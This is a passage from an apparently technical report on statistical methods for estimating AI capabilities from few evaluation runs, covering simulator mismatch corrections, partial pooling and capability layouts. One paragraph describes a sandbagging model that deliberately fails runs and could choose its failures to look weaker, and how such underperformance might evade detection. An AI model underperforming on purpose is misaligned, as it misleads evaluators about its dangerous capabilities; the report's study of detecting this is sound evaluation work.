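The test rejected the correct model in 3.6% of 1,000 simulated epidemics, using a 5% threshold adjusted for testing five models at once. It rejected two of the wrong models 42% of the time and another 35% of the time. It rejected the fourth wrong model, in which people can lose their immunity, only 3.7% of the time. Chatha and colleagues suggest that this model is indistinguishable from the correct one when immunity fades slowly.

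Another analysis used data from a 1971 influenza outbreak on the remote island of Tristan da Cunha, where 92 of the 284 inhabitants fell ill twice. The test failed to reject a model in which nobody could catch the disease a second time. The test used only smoothed counts of new cases, not records of who was ill. The counts also didn't show how many cases had gone unreported, because a small number of recorded cases could mean either a less infectious disease or poor reporting. Evaluators have the same difficulty telling a weak AI model from a badly elicited one.

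### What pass-or-fail results can reveal

Nobody appears to have published a test of these checks on pass-or-fail results from AI evaluations, but the simplest cases can be worked out with arithmetic. With ten runs on one task and every success rate equally likely beforehand, the simulator produces each number of passes, from zero to ten, equally often. No result is unusual, so a test based on the number of passes can't detect a mismatch.

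The order of the runs might provide a little more information. If the first five runs fail and the last five pass, something probably changed halfway. When five of ten runs pass and nothing has changed, the failures all come first or all come last less than 1% of the time.

In the earlier example, where a capable model passes 30% of runs and an incapable one passes 2%, the most common result is ten failures, which occurs in 66% of simulated campaigns. With a 5% threshold, only results with five or more passes would be flagged. The check could therefore detect a model that is stronger than the simulator allows, but it could not detect that the evaluators had failed to draw out a model's ability.

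Comparing two simulators directly doesn't show which is right either. Ten failures occur in 65.9% of campaigns if elicitation can't fail and in 69.1% if it has a 20% chance of failing. The ratio of these probabilities, the Bayes factor, is 1.05, so the results barely favor the second simulator. Yet the probability that the model is capable is about six times as high under that simulator.

With so little data, the network has little need to extrapolate. If it receives only the number of passes in ten runs, it has eleven possible inputs, and each will normally have appeared many times in training. It should therefore give nearly the exact posterior for its simulator, and the main danger is that the simulator is wrong. Extrapolation becomes a bigger risk when a campaign has hundreds of runs on different tasks, or when the network also receives run times and token counts.

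Larger campaigns also make some mismatches visible. Suppose a model passes 70% of runs on every task, but one grader in ten is broken and fails everything. With ten runs on each of ten tasks, the evaluator would probably see at least one task with ten failures. If that task's grader worked, the chance of ten failures would be about six in a million. With one run on each of 100 tasks, the results would look the same as those from a model that passes 63% of the time. Repeated runs help only if the simulator doesn't already allow for very hard tasks, because such tasks would also explain the failures.

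Ten runs can be enough to reveal an unusual pattern of passes across task difficulty. Suppose a campaign has five easy tasks with difficulty −2 and five hard ones with difficulty 2, with a = 1, and the model passes five of the ten. Under the item response formula, two or more of those passes will be on hard tasks only 2.3% of the time, whatever the model's ability. If a model with an ability of 4 deliberately fails half its runs at random and still passes five, two or more will be on hard tasks 85% of the time. Psychologists use person-fit statistics to look for patterns like this. But there is no pattern if the model fails all ten tasks, and a sandbagging model could also choose its failures to look like a weaker model's.

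An evaluator can't identify a shortfall that looks like lower ability from one model, even with unlimited runs, but could use results from many models to detect that scores are lower than the prior predicts. Suppose the simulator's prior for ability has a standard deviation of 2 and every real model has an unmodelled shortfall of 1. Even if each campaign measured performance perfectly, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect the difference only 8% of the time with one model and 20% of the time with five. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 32 models, and the evaluator still couldn't tell whether the models were badly elicited or weaker than expected.

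## Corrections for simulator mismatch and how they were tested

Corrections are for cases where a simulator may be wrong in an unknown way. An evaluator who knows what is wrong can fix the simulator directly, for instance by adding broken graders to the simulation. Kelly and colleagues sort corrections into three families. Robust summaries leave out the parts of the data that the simulator gets wrong, generalised Bayesian methods change how the data update the prior, and error models describe the gap between simulated and real results. Two further approaches, domain adaptation and calibration, use extra real data to characterise the gap.

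Most of these methods deliberately depart from the posterior that Bayes' rule gives for the assumed simulator. They usually aim for the posterior that cleaned-up data would have given, as Elsemüller, Pratz and colleagues (2025) explain in *Does Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Improve the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference?* Cleaning removes whatever disagrees with the simulator, which helps if the disagreement comes from a faulty grader but is dangerous if it comes from a model that is stronger than anyone expected.

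### Summaries that leave out the misfit

In the earlier example of a model that passes 70% of its runs, one broken grader in ten lowers the average recorded pass rate to 63% but leaves the median across ten tasks at about 70%. A network that receives only the median would therefore estimate the model's ability almost correctly, even if nobody knew the grader was broken.

Kelly and colleagues give a condition for choosing such summaries. Let b(θ) be the average value of the summaries in simulations with hidden values θ, and let b\* be their average value in reality. The summaries are compatible with the simulator if

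min over θ of d(b\*, b(θ)) = 0,

where d is a distance. Some θ then reproduces the real summaries, even if no θ reproduces the full data.

In *Learning Robust Statistics for Simulation-based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2023), the summary network finds compatible summaries during training. It minimises

L + λ × MMD²(simulated summaries, real summaries),

where L is the usual NPE loss and MMD is the same distance that Schmitt and colleagues use to detect mismatch. On a faulty version of the Ricker model, which describes fluctuating animal populations, the resulting posterior lay around the true values. The method has to be run again for each new dataset, and the weight λ needs care. If it is too large, the easiest way to make the summaries match is to throw away all the information, and the network returns the prior.

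*Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* avoids retraining:

1. Train an ordinary NPE network.
2. With the same simulations, train a second model that predicts how individual data points are distributed for any given summary.
3. Search for the summary whose predicted distribution is closest to the real data points, again using MMD.
4. Give that summary to the NPE network, which stays unchanged.

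A few outliers barely change the MMD or, therefore, the chosen summary. The paper reports large gains in robustness on synthetic and real problems with little extra computation. It assumes that most data points come from the simulator and the rest from an arbitrary other source.

Robust summaries have two drawbacks for evaluators. If the only summary is the overall pass rate, it is always compatible with the simulator, because some ability produces any rate between 0 and 1. The correction then can't detect a mismatch, even if broken graders have made the estimate too low. The second, worse drawback is that robust summaries can hide rare successes. Suppose a model passes three of ten runs on one task and none on nine others. The median pass rate across tasks is zero, and a method that treats the three passes as contamination discards the only sign that the model is dangerous.

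### Changing the update rule

Generalised Bayesian inference replaces the likelihood with a loss ℓ that measures how badly θ fits the data:

p(θ|x) ∝ p(θ) × exp(−β ℓ(θ, x)).

If ℓ is the negative log-likelihood and β is 1, this is Bayes' rule. With β between 0 and 1 it gives a power posterior, which in effect counts each run as a fraction β of a run.

Sun, Nicholls and Lee (2026), in *Amortized Simulation-Based Inference in Generalized Bayes via Neural Posterior Estimation*, train one network for a whole range of β. In one version, the user simulates pairs of θ and x once and trains a separate network to estimate the likelihood p(x|θ). Each pair then gets a weight proportional to p(x|θ)^(β − 1), and the weighted pairs train a posterior network that takes β as an extra input. With this posterior network, an evaluator could immediately see how a conclusion changes as trust in the data falls.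 On four benchmark problems, the network's accuracy in computing power posteriors was competitive with that of MCMC methods that have to start again for every dataset and every β. These comparisons don't show whether power posteriors are closer to the truth when the simulator is wrong.

The ten-failures example suggests that they often aren't. In the simulator without failed elicitation, setting β to 0.5 counts ten failures as five and raises the probability that the model is capable from 0.9% to 4.4%. This is close to the 5.4% from the simulator with a 20% chance of failed elicitation. After twenty failures, however, the power posterior gives 0.9% and the simulator with failed elicitation gives 4.8%. To match that simulator, β would have to be 0.44 after ten failures and 0.24 after twenty. A power posterior only slows the fall in the probability, whereas the chance of failed elicitation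 keeps the probability from falling below a fixed level.

Kelly and colleagues report a similar problem in earlier work. Researchers who raised simulation-based likelihoods to a power found this ineffective or even harmful, because it changes the width of the posterior without moving its peak.

Power posteriors also discount good and bad data equally, as *Amortised and provably-robust simulation-based inference* points out. Its method trains a network to estimate the likelihood, then scores each θ by the slope of the log-likelihood at the real data points, giving less weight to points far from the rest. In the test where one-sided outliers distorted neural likelihood estimation, this method's posterior stayed centred on the right values. The paper proves that the method is robust to outliers, the first such guarantee for amortised inference, and a restricted version needs no MCMC. The method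 can't be applied to pass/fail results, which have no slope, but evaluators could use it for run times or token counts.

A guarantee may also apply to a different quantity from the one the evaluator wants. *Robust Simulation Based Inference* (Tomaselli, Ventura and Wasserman, 2025) constructs confidence sets that remain valid when the simulator is wrong, but only for the θ that brings the simulator closest to reality. In the earlier example, broken graders made a model with an ability of 3 look like one with an ability of about 2, so such a set would reliably contain a value near 2.

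### Modelling the error

An error model adds a step between the simulated results x and the real results y:

p(y|θ) = ∫ p(x|θ) p(y|x) dx.

The grading step in the evaluation simulator is an error model, and the elicitation shortfall serves much the same purpose. Both describe errors with a known kind of cause. When the cause is unknown, statisticians use general-purpose error models.

*Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* (Kelly, Frazier and colleagues, 2026) builds on a method that Ward and colleagues introduced in 2022. That method assumes that each summary of the real data differs from its simulated counterpart either by a tiny amount or by an amount drawn from a distribution that allows very large errors. It finds "denoised" summaries that the simulator could plausibly produce and that are close to the real ones under this error model, then gives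 them to the NPE network. It also reports how likely each summary is to be wrong.

The 2026 paper adds a step before training that gives more weight to simulations that resemble the real data. This helps when most simulations are unusable, as in one detailed model of a neuron, where 99.98% of simulations from the prior had undefined features. On two artificial problems and one real one, the combined method was more stable and better calibrated than standard methods. Evaluators would benefit less from the step, because a simulated campaign always produces a usable table of passes and fails. Like sequential training, the step also makes the network specific to one set of results.

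A general-purpose error model can hide an important choice. Suppose an AI model passes 10% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, a pattern that no level of ability can explain. The graders for the easy tasks may be rejecting valid solutions, in which case the model is strong, or solutions to the hard tasks may have leaked into its training data, in which case it is weak. The denoised summaries will depend on which pass rate the error model's settings, chosen in advance, allow to change more easily.

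With many real datasets, a network can learn the size of the errors instead. O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore (2025) describe such a method in *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models*. It doesn't require the true θ for any real dataset:

1. Train one network to estimate the simulator's likelihood and another to estimate the posterior.
2. Assume that real data equal simulated data plus bell-curve noise with an average of zero. The size of the noise can depend on θ.
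3. Adjust the noise and the posterior network together until the noisy simulator explains the real datasets as well as possible.
4. Fix the noise, add it to the simulations, and train the posterior network a little more.

The researchers used 100,000 simulations and 10,000 "real" datasets for each of four main problems, and tested the networks on 1,000 more. The "real" data came from a second simulator, so the true values were known. A fifth problem was an example of failure. The table shows actual coverage minus stated coverage, averaged over all levels. Zero is ideal, negative numbers mean overconfidence, and −0.5 would mean the posterior's regions never contain the true value.

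| What the simulator gets wrong | Ordinary NPE | NPE with fixed noise | Domain adaptation | Learned error model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead cells missing from the centres of tumours | −0.44 | 0.00 | −0.44 | 0.00 |
| Weekend delays in reporting an epidemic | −0.45 | 0.09 | −0.48 | 0.05 |
| Noisier measurements of a pendulum | −0.45 | −0.21 | −0.39 | 0.19 |
| Stars from an unusual population | −0.29 | −0.49 | −0.24 | 0.01 |
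| A pendulum that gradually loses energy | −0.47 | −0.42 | −0.47 | −0.47 |

Fixed noise worked when it happened to match the simulator's error. The learned error model worked on all four main problems, though it was too cautious on one. Training it took 23 to 26 minutes on a graphics processor, compared with 6 or 7 for ordinary NPE. It was also somewhat too cautious when the simulator was correct. On a version of the epidemic problem with a correct simulator, it scored 0.13, compared with 0.02 for NPE.

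No evaluator has 10,000 campaigns. According to the paper's appendix, about 10 real datasets were enough on the tumour problem, but its main text describes the method as stable above 100. An evaluator might reach those numbers by treating each task as a dataset, but only for errors that differ between tasks. A shortfall that affects the whole campaign would still count as a single observation. The zero-average noise is also a poor description of elicitation shortfalls, which can only make a model look weaker.

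### Making real and simulated results look alike

Domain adaptation also uses real data without known answers. The summary network processes simulated and real datasets, and training penalises any difference between the two sets of summaries. The penalty can be an MMD term, as in the robust-summary method, but with many real datasets instead of one. In the adversarial version, a second network learns to classify summaries as real or simulated, and the summary network learns to produce summaries that the second network can't classify correctly. Ideally, the summaries keep only information that means the same thing in simulated and real data.

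Elsemüller and colleagues tested when domain adaptation helps. Their first problem was to estimate two averages from 100 noisy points. They trained the networks on 49,920 simulated datasets and the same number of "real" ones. When some of the real points were corrupted, both forms of domain adaptation were much more accurate and better calibrated than NPE, and did better than the exact posterior of the wrong simulator. When the real averages came from a different prior, both forms were worse than NPE. With larger noise, the adversarial version failed badly on the real data but performed well on simulated data, so a calibration test on simulations would not have detected the failure.

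The second problem was to recover handwritten digits from blurred images of 256 pixels. With two rows of pixels blacked out, ordinary NPE had a typical error of 0.326 and the best adversarial network had 0.173. With extra blur, the errors were 0.169 and 0.109, respectively. But when the digits came from another collection with narrower margins, NPE's error was 0.252 and every domain-adaptation network's was at least 0.312. The networks did make the summaries more alike, but by discarding what was different about the new digits.

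The penalty's weight also had a large effect. In the blur test, raising it from 0.01 to 0.1 increased the MMD version's error from 0.134 to 0.323, because the summaries lost nearly all their information. *Learning Robust Statistics for Simulation-based Inference under Model Misspecification* suggested that its related method could handle a wrong prior, but it tested this on only one dataset, and Elsemüller and colleagues could not reproduce the result.

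A new generation of AI models is like the second collection of digits. Suppose the simulator's abilities have an average of 0 and the real models average 1.5. If domain adaptation makes the two sets of summaries match perfectly, the average real model will get an estimate of 0, which removes the improvement the evaluation was supposed to measure. Elsemüller and colleagues recommend checking that the aligned network also predicts the real data better. That check exposed the wrong prior in their tests, but it can't expose a mismatch that leaves the predictions unchanged.

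### Why the results alone can't settle it

In the table, every method fails on the pendulum that loses energy. In the simulator, each swing is as wide as the last. Real swings shrink, so the data resemble those from a pendulum that started with a smaller swing. The data don't look unusual, and each method underestimates the starting swing with high confidence. O'Callaghan and colleagues conclude that only outside information can help, such as real cases with known answers.

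Poor elicitation creates the same problem, because the results depend only on capability minus shortfall. A strong model elicited badly can therefore produce the same results as a weak model elicited well, and a method that uses only the results must give both the same posterior, whatever its loss function or network. A narrow posterior is wrong for at least one of the models, while the width of a posterior that includes both capabilities comes from an assumption about how large shortfalls can be.

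Each correction therefore replaces the assumption that the simulator is right with a weaker one, which can be a great improvement when the weaker assumption is true. In many sciences, corrupted data points are uninformative, and the tests reflect that. Nobody seems to have tested these methods on AI evaluations, where the main worry is that the runs understate what a model can do.

### Calibration on real cases with known answers

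Calibration in this sense means correcting the posterior with real datasets whose true θ is known. Physicists can often get such datasets. *Mind the Gap* (2025) uses control data from particle physics to learn a mapping between simulated and real measurements, and finds that this corrects the mismatch well enough for inference.

The best-known general method is RoPE, by Wehenkel and colleagues, which *Inductive Domain Transfer In Misspecified Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) describes and extends. For each labelled case, the user runs the simulator with the known θ and adjusts the summary network until the real and simulated summaries agree. RoPE then matches a batch of new real datasets to fresh simulations and, for each dataset, averages the posteriors of the simulations matched to it. It works badly without a sizeable batch, and an evaluator usually has only one new model. With three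 test datasets, *MA-SBI* (2026) found that RoPE averaged the posteriors of the wrong simulations and collapsed. The 2025 extension removes the need for a batch, while *MA-SBI* uses written side information to estimate how far the data have shifted. An evaluator might be able to use logs of crashes and configuration errors as this side information.

RoPE also assumes that the real result y adds no information about θ once the simulated result x is known. *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (Ruhlmann, Arbel and colleagues, 2025) points out that this assumption fails if the simulator ignores part of θ. For example, a simulator might represent skill at finding software vulnerabilities but leave out the ability to recover from mistakes, which also affects real runs.

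Their own method doesn't need this assumption. It starts with an NPE network trained on simulations and uses the labelled cases twice. First, it simulates a result for each known θ and learns which simulated results correspond to which real ones. The NPE network turns those simulated results into a rough posterior. Second, another network learns to move samples from the rough posterior towards the true values in the labelled cases. The rough posterior is usually much closer to the answer than random noise, so a small labelled set can be enough. The method improved accuracy and uncertainty estimates on artificial and real problems.

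The precision of a corrected estimate depends on how many labelled models the evaluator has. Suppose the campaigns are large, and the gap between estimated and true capability varies between models with a standard deviation of 1. If the evaluator knew the average gap and its spread exactly, a 95% interval for a new model would extend 2.0 units either side of the corrected estimate. If the evaluator estimated both from ten labelled models whose gaps also had a standard deviation of 1, the interval would extend 2.4 units. With three such models it would extend 5.0 units, which is nearly useless.

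Labelled models are hard to find because latent capability is never observed directly. Researchers can plant hidden abilities in models, but these may behave differently from natural ones. Older models offer rougher labels. If the buffer-overflow tasks were all equally difficult and a = 1, GPT-4 Turbo's jump from 5% to 71% means the first campaign had a shortfall of at least 3.8 units. Such cases give only lower bounds, and people are more likely to publish dramatic improvements than failed attempts, so a collection of these cases could exaggerate the typical shortfall.

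### Which corrections suit an evaluation campaign

The corrections require quite different kinds of data.

| Correction | Added assumption | Real campaigns | Continuous results? | Known capabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust summaries | Results that don't fit are uninformative | One, with many comparable runs | No | No |
| Power posteriors | All runs are equally unreliable | One | No | No |
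| Weighted slopes | Extreme values are mistakes | One, with many results | Yes | No |
| Fixed error model | Errors have the chosen shape | One | Usually | No |
| Learned error model | Errors have the chosen shape and the same pattern in every campaign | At least 10 to 100 | Usually | No |
| Domain adaptation | Real and simulated models have similar abilities | Many (the tests used 1,000 or more) | No | No |
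| Calibration | The new model resembles the labelled ones | One, plus perhaps ten or more labelled ones | No | Yes |

("Usually" means that the common versions use bell-curve errors, which suit pass rates over many runs better than single passes and fails.)

For one campaign of pass-or-fail results, the best choice is probably an error model written into the simulator, with separate terms for the shortfall and for faulty graders. It needs no special method, and others can see and dispute its assumptions. Labelled cases would then be most useful as evidence for the prior on the shortfall. Domain adaptation looks like the worst choice, because it needs the most campaigns and is least reliable when models are improving.

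### Borrowing from earlier models

Evaluators do have one plentiful source of extra data, which is the results of earlier models on the same tasks. Medical statisticians face a similar situation when they supplement a small trial with patients from an older one. The simplest method is the power prior, which counts each old result as a fraction a₀ of a new one:

p(θ | new, old) ∝ p(θ) × p(new | θ) × p(old | θ)^a₀.

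Suppose an old model passed 10 of 100 runs, a new one passed 6 of 10, and every success rate was equally likely beforehand. Ignoring the old results gives a posterior mean of 58% for the new model's success rate. Counting them fully gives 15%, and counting them at a tenth of their weight gives 36%. Including the old results makes the estimate look more precise, but pulls it towards the weaker model's success rate.

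Dynamic borrowing is meant to use the data to set the weight given to old results. One version mixes a prior based on the old results with a vague one. If the first prior starts with 80% of the weight, 6 passes in 10 runs cut its share to 2%, and the estimated pass rate is 57%. If the new model fails all ten runs, however, that share rises to 94%. A strong model that the evaluators elicited badly looks just like its weaker predecessor, so the method relies most heavily on the old results when they are most misleading.

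*Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation* trains a network to control how much it borrows from an old study when analyzing a new one. The simulator generates pairs of old and new studies, some alike and others different, and the network outputs a posterior for the new study from summaries of both. The studies can differ through covariate shift (different kinds of patients) and outcome drift (different outcomes for similar patients). For AI models, the equivalents would be a different mix of tasks and a different success rate on the same tasks. Reweighting the old data can correct covariate shift but not outcome drift.

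In simulations covering six kinds of similarity and difference, the network did best under outcome drift. In the harder cases, its bias was as little as one fifth that of the best classical method, and its false positive rate stayed close to the intended level. Each analysis took about 8 milliseconds, roughly a thousand times faster than MCMC. The test on real data used two groups of people with mild cognitive impairment, who developed dementia at different rates. The network estimated the later group's risk more accurately than simple borrowing did, so the method's benefit when groups differ this much is that it avoids the error simple borrowing introduces. The paper doesn't claim that the older data made the estimate more precise.

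The network's estimates are valid only for the kinds of difference between old and new models that its simulator included. If the simulated new models are at most two units stronger than the old ones, a model four units stronger is outside the training range. A new model is clearly too unlike the old ones if it passes tasks that none of them passed, or if its estimate changes substantially when the evaluator leaves out the old results. In those cases the evaluator should stop using the old models' abilities to estimate the new model's. Information about the graders is safer to reuse, provided the new model's solutions look similar enough to the old ones for the graders to make the same mistakes. After a campaign with no successes, agreement between old and new results is a weak reason to use the old model's ability as a guide, and the evaluator needs separate evidence about elicitation first.

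## Statistical models fitted to a few costly evaluation runs

Evaluators can borrow information from other tasks in the same campaign and from earlier AI models. Conventional statistical models can do this without simulated campaigns or neural networks, and two government institutes have published versions for AI evaluations. Neural posterior estimation (NPE) is worth the extra trouble only if it does better than these models.

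### Partial pooling

Suppose an evaluator runs an AI model five times on each of ten tasks. The evaluator could estimate each task's success rate separately, but five runs give only a rough estimate. Averaging all 50 runs gives a more precise estimate but hides any differences between the tasks. Partial pooling is a compromise that assumes the tasks' success rates come from a common distribution, so the results on every task help to estimate the rate on each one.

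In their tests of small evaluations with related questions, Bowyer and colleagues used a convenient version. Each task's success rate is a draw from Beta(dm, d(1 − m)), where m is the average rate across tasks and d is larger when the tasks are more alike. If m and d are known, the estimate for a task with s successes in n runs is

(dm + s)/(d + n).

The other tasks therefore count as d extra runs with a success rate of m. With m = 10% and d = 10, one success in five runs gives an estimate of 13% instead of 20%. Over many such tasks, pooling cuts the typical error from 12.8 percentage points to 7.4. An evaluator who analysed each task separately would need 15 runs per task to get the same error.

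In practice the evaluator has to estimate m and d too, which reduces the gain. Estimating d is especially hard with only a few tasks, because d describes how much tasks differ from one another.

### HiBayES

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) describe AISI's approach to partial pooling in *HiBayES*. It uses hierarchical logistic models, which work with the log-odds of success. For an AI model tested in several domains, the chance pⱼ of a correct answer in domain j follows

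log[pⱼ/(1 − pⱼ)] = αⱼ, where αⱼ ~ Normal(μ, σ).

Here μ is the average across domains and σ is the spread between them. The evaluator can add more levels for subdomains, tasks or AI models, and the software fits the whole structure with MCMC.

The paper's first example is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. HiBayES estimates its success rate at 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). A plain average over all the answers would be about 78%, because most of the questions test reasoning. HiBayES estimates overall performance as midway between the two domains, with an interval wide enough to include both domains' rates. That width is reasonable because two domains are weak evidence about performance in a third.

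Another example is closer to a dangerous-capability evaluation. Four AI models attempted the 165 tasks of GAIA, a benchmark for agents, with ten attempts per task. Two of the models ran at several levels of reasoning effort. On most tasks the attempts either all passed or all failed. A beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success rate, predicted these results better than an ordinary binomial model. More reasoning effort helped o3-mini on tasks of every difficulty but didn't clearly help o1 on the hard ones. An evaluator can use estimates like these to compare only the elicitation settings that have been tried.

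Luettgau and colleagues say that HiBayES gives robust estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. They don't measure coverage to test this claim, and their examples use much more data. The smallest of the coding and reasoning benchmarks has 257 questions, and GAIA's ten attempts per task add up to 11,650 observations.

The priors in the first example would also be a poor choice for a small campaign. The prior for σ is half of a bell curve with a scale of 0.1, which implies that success rates near 50% usually differ between domains by only a few percentage points. The example had thousands of answers, which were enough to override this prior. But if an AI model got 2 of 10 coding questions and 8 of 10 reasoning questions right, the same priors would give estimates of about 49% and 51%. Users can choose a wider prior, and Luettgau and colleagues recommend checking what a prior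 implies before fitting the model. UK AISI's *HiBayES* software page also recommends exploring the data and proposing candidate models before fitting.

One of the paper's rules for comparing AI models is also unsafe with few runs. Under this rule, two models count as equivalent if one's interval lies entirely inside the other's. Suppose an old model passes 300 of 1,000 runs and a new one passes 3 of 10. If every success rate was equally likely beforehand, the old model's interval is about 27% to 33% and the new one's is about 11% to 61%. The two would count as equivalent, even though the new model might succeed nearly twice as often.

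### Tests of pooling with little data

Bowyer and colleagues provide better evidence that pooling works on small samples. They simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions in clusters, such as several questions about one passage of text. Only the intervals from the Bayesian model that allowed for the clusters had the right coverage at every size. However, they analysed the data using the same distributions that had generated it, so they tested the model only with a correct simulator.

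*HSPR* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested pooling on real records from SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks in which agents fix software problems. The method estimates a new agent's score on a full benchmark from a tenth of the tasks, using other agents' results. It groups tasks that were passed by the same agents and failed by the same agents, and treats the new agent's success rate on each group as uncertain. It also chooses which task to run next. The table compares its average error, in percentage points, with the errors of two simpler methods that used randomly chosen tasks.

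| Benchmark | Tasks run | Other agents | Raw average | Regression on other agents' results | HSPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | 30 of 300 | 26–27 | 6.6 | 4.9 | 1.9 |
| Verified | 50 of 500 | 52–53 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Full | 229 of 2,294 | 10–11 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Pro | 73 of 730 | 10–11 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 2.1 |

HSPR was much more accurate than the raw average on every benchmark, partly because it chose informative tasks. The simple regression was less accurate than the raw average on the two benchmarks with few other agents, so borrowing information from other agents doesn't always improve the estimate. Because the new agents could share a base model or scaffold with the others, these tests don't show how well the method would work for a frontier model far stronger than any in the records. The same concern applies to ability scales that pool many AI systems, such as the Epoch Capabilities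 Index.

### The benchmark and the wider population

An evaluator also has to decide which success rate to estimate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, the success rate on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, the success rate on all the similar questions that could have been included. The paper is report AI 800-3 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

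With M tasks and N runs of each, the squared standard error for generalised accuracy is

B/M + W/(MN),

where B is the variance of the true success rates between tasks and W is the average variance between runs of the same task. For benchmark accuracy only W/(MN) counts, because the tasks are fixed. Extra runs of the same tasks reduce W/(MN), but only extra tasks reduce B/M.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives an example with 20 tasks, 20 runs of each and an average score of 48%. Treating the 400 runs as independent tasks gives a 95% interval of about ±5 percentage points. Accounting for there being only 20 tasks widens it to about ±14 points. If an AI model always passes or always fails each task, as often happened on GAIA, repeat runs provide almost no information about how it would do on other tasks.

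Confidence intervals can be far too narrow if they ignore some sources of variation. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) simulated evaluations of agents that operate a computer, basing the success rates and noise on real results. Intervals that allowed only for variation between runs contained the true overall score 17% of the time, not the intended 95%. Also allowing for variation between task configurations raised this to 56%, and allowing for variation between scenarios as well raised it to 95%.

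Keller and colleagues tested 22 AI models on three benchmarks and analysed the results with generalised linear mixed models (GLMMs), the same family as the models in HiBayES. In a simple GLMM, the log-odds of success are θ − b, where θ is the AI model's ability and b is the question's difficulty, drawn from a bell curve. This is the item response formula with a = 1.

NIST's summary compares the intervals on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The usual method divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. This gives intervals that are much too wide for benchmark accuracy, because it includes differences between questions, which don't matter when the questions are fixed. The usual intervals are valid for generalised accuracy, but running each question several times narrows them, and a GLMM narrows them further. The estimates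 themselves barely change. Some pairs of AI models differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

The GLMM is more precise because it makes more assumptions, such as the shape of the distribution of difficulty. Evaluators can check some of these assumptions with data from 22 AI models and many questions, but they mostly can't with one AI model and a dozen runs. In that case, a narrow interval may reflect little more than the assumptions.

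GLMMs can also show where further runs would help. The AI models averaged about 83% on two parts of the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, one about reading tables and the other about spotting invalid arguments. Compared with the argument questions, the table questions gave more consistent results when a model repeated a question, but results varied more between questions. It would therefore be more useful to repeat the argument questions and to add new table questions.

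For dangerous capabilities, generalised accuracy is usually closer to what matters, because real attackers won't restrict themselves to the evaluator's tasks. But the calculation treats those tasks as a random sample of the wider population. Evaluators build the tasks they can afford and run safely, so the most dangerous real tasks may differ from the tested ones in ways that no interval accounts for.

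### Inferring several abilities at once

To attack a network, an agent must find a vulnerability and then move through the network. A low success rate alone doesn't show which ability the agent lacks. Burden, Voudouris and colleagues introduced measurement layouts in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*. These layouts estimate several abilities together by comparing results on tasks with different demands.

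Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of being able to find vulnerabilities and, independently, a 50% chance of being able to move through a network. It passes a task 90% of the time if it has every ability the task needs, and 5% of the time otherwise. If it fails the full attack once, which requires both abilities, the chance that it lacks each one rises to 64%. If it then passes a task that only requires finding a vulnerability, the chance that it lacks that ability falls to 9%, while the chance that it can't move through a network rises to 87%.

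A measurement layout extends this reasoning to graded abilities and many tasks. The evaluator labels each task with its demands and writes a formula for how the abilities combine. When a task needs two abilities and neither can replace the other, the formula multiplies their chances of being sufficient:

P(success) = logistic(first ability − first demand) × logistic(second ability − second demand).

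If one ability can make up for the other, the formula adds them instead. The layout can also include unexplained noise and biases, such as a tendency to turn left. MCMC then estimates the agent's abilities.

Burden and colleagues first analysed 68 agents from a competition in which agents looked for rewards in a simulated 3D arena. They used the layout to estimate each agent's navigation and vision from 69 tasks. For agents that passed between 20% and 70% of tasks, the layout predicted success on held-out tasks better than the agent's average score did. For the strongest and weakest agents, there was little variation left to explain.

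Nobody knew the true abilities of these agents, so the researchers also ran a blind test. One team simulated the results of 30 artificial agents on tests of object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when they are out of sight. The other team knew the test battery but not how the first team had designed the agents. It built a model with seven abilities, including memory and handling ramps, and used it to describe about 75% of the agents correctly. The model was especially good at finding the single weakness of an otherwise capable agent.

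For object permanence itself, the typical error was 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is large, because guessing 0.5 every time would give an error of 0.29 if true abilities were spread evenly over the scale. For the 13 agents whose behaviour depended only on features in the layout, the error was 0.13. So the method worked well when its description of the tasks was right, but much less well when that description left out something that affected an agent's behaviour.

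The layout also failed to identify "fraudsters", agents that used tricks such as going to the last place they had seen the reward. An AI model could similarly pass a cyber task by recognising a published solution, and a layout that didn't allow for this would overestimate its skill.

Labelling the demands is also difficult. NIST reports that the question writers' difficulty ratings for GPQA-Diamond were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the AI models. Experts' ratings of cyber or biology tasks might be equally unreliable guides to how hard those tasks are for an AI model.

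### When the dangerous task is unlike the rest

Pooling treats the tasks as exchangeable, so it can mislead when one of them is unusual. Suppose a model has an average success rate of 10% on ordinary cyber tasks, with d = 10 as before, and passes three of five runs on a simulated attack on a power station. Pooling this task with the others gives an estimated success rate of 27% and a 3% chance that the true rate is above one half. Analysing the task alone, treating every success rate as equally likely beforehand, raises the estimate to 57% and the chance to 66%.

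The pooled estimate is correct if the attack is like the other tasks, because unusually good results are often partly luck. But if the AI model is unusually good at this kind of attack, pooling hides the campaign's most important finding.

Pooling can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. If a model passes 90% of the ordinary tasks and fails all five runs of the attack, the same formula still estimates a 60% success rate on the attack. That estimate is far too high if the attack is known to be much harder than the other tasks.

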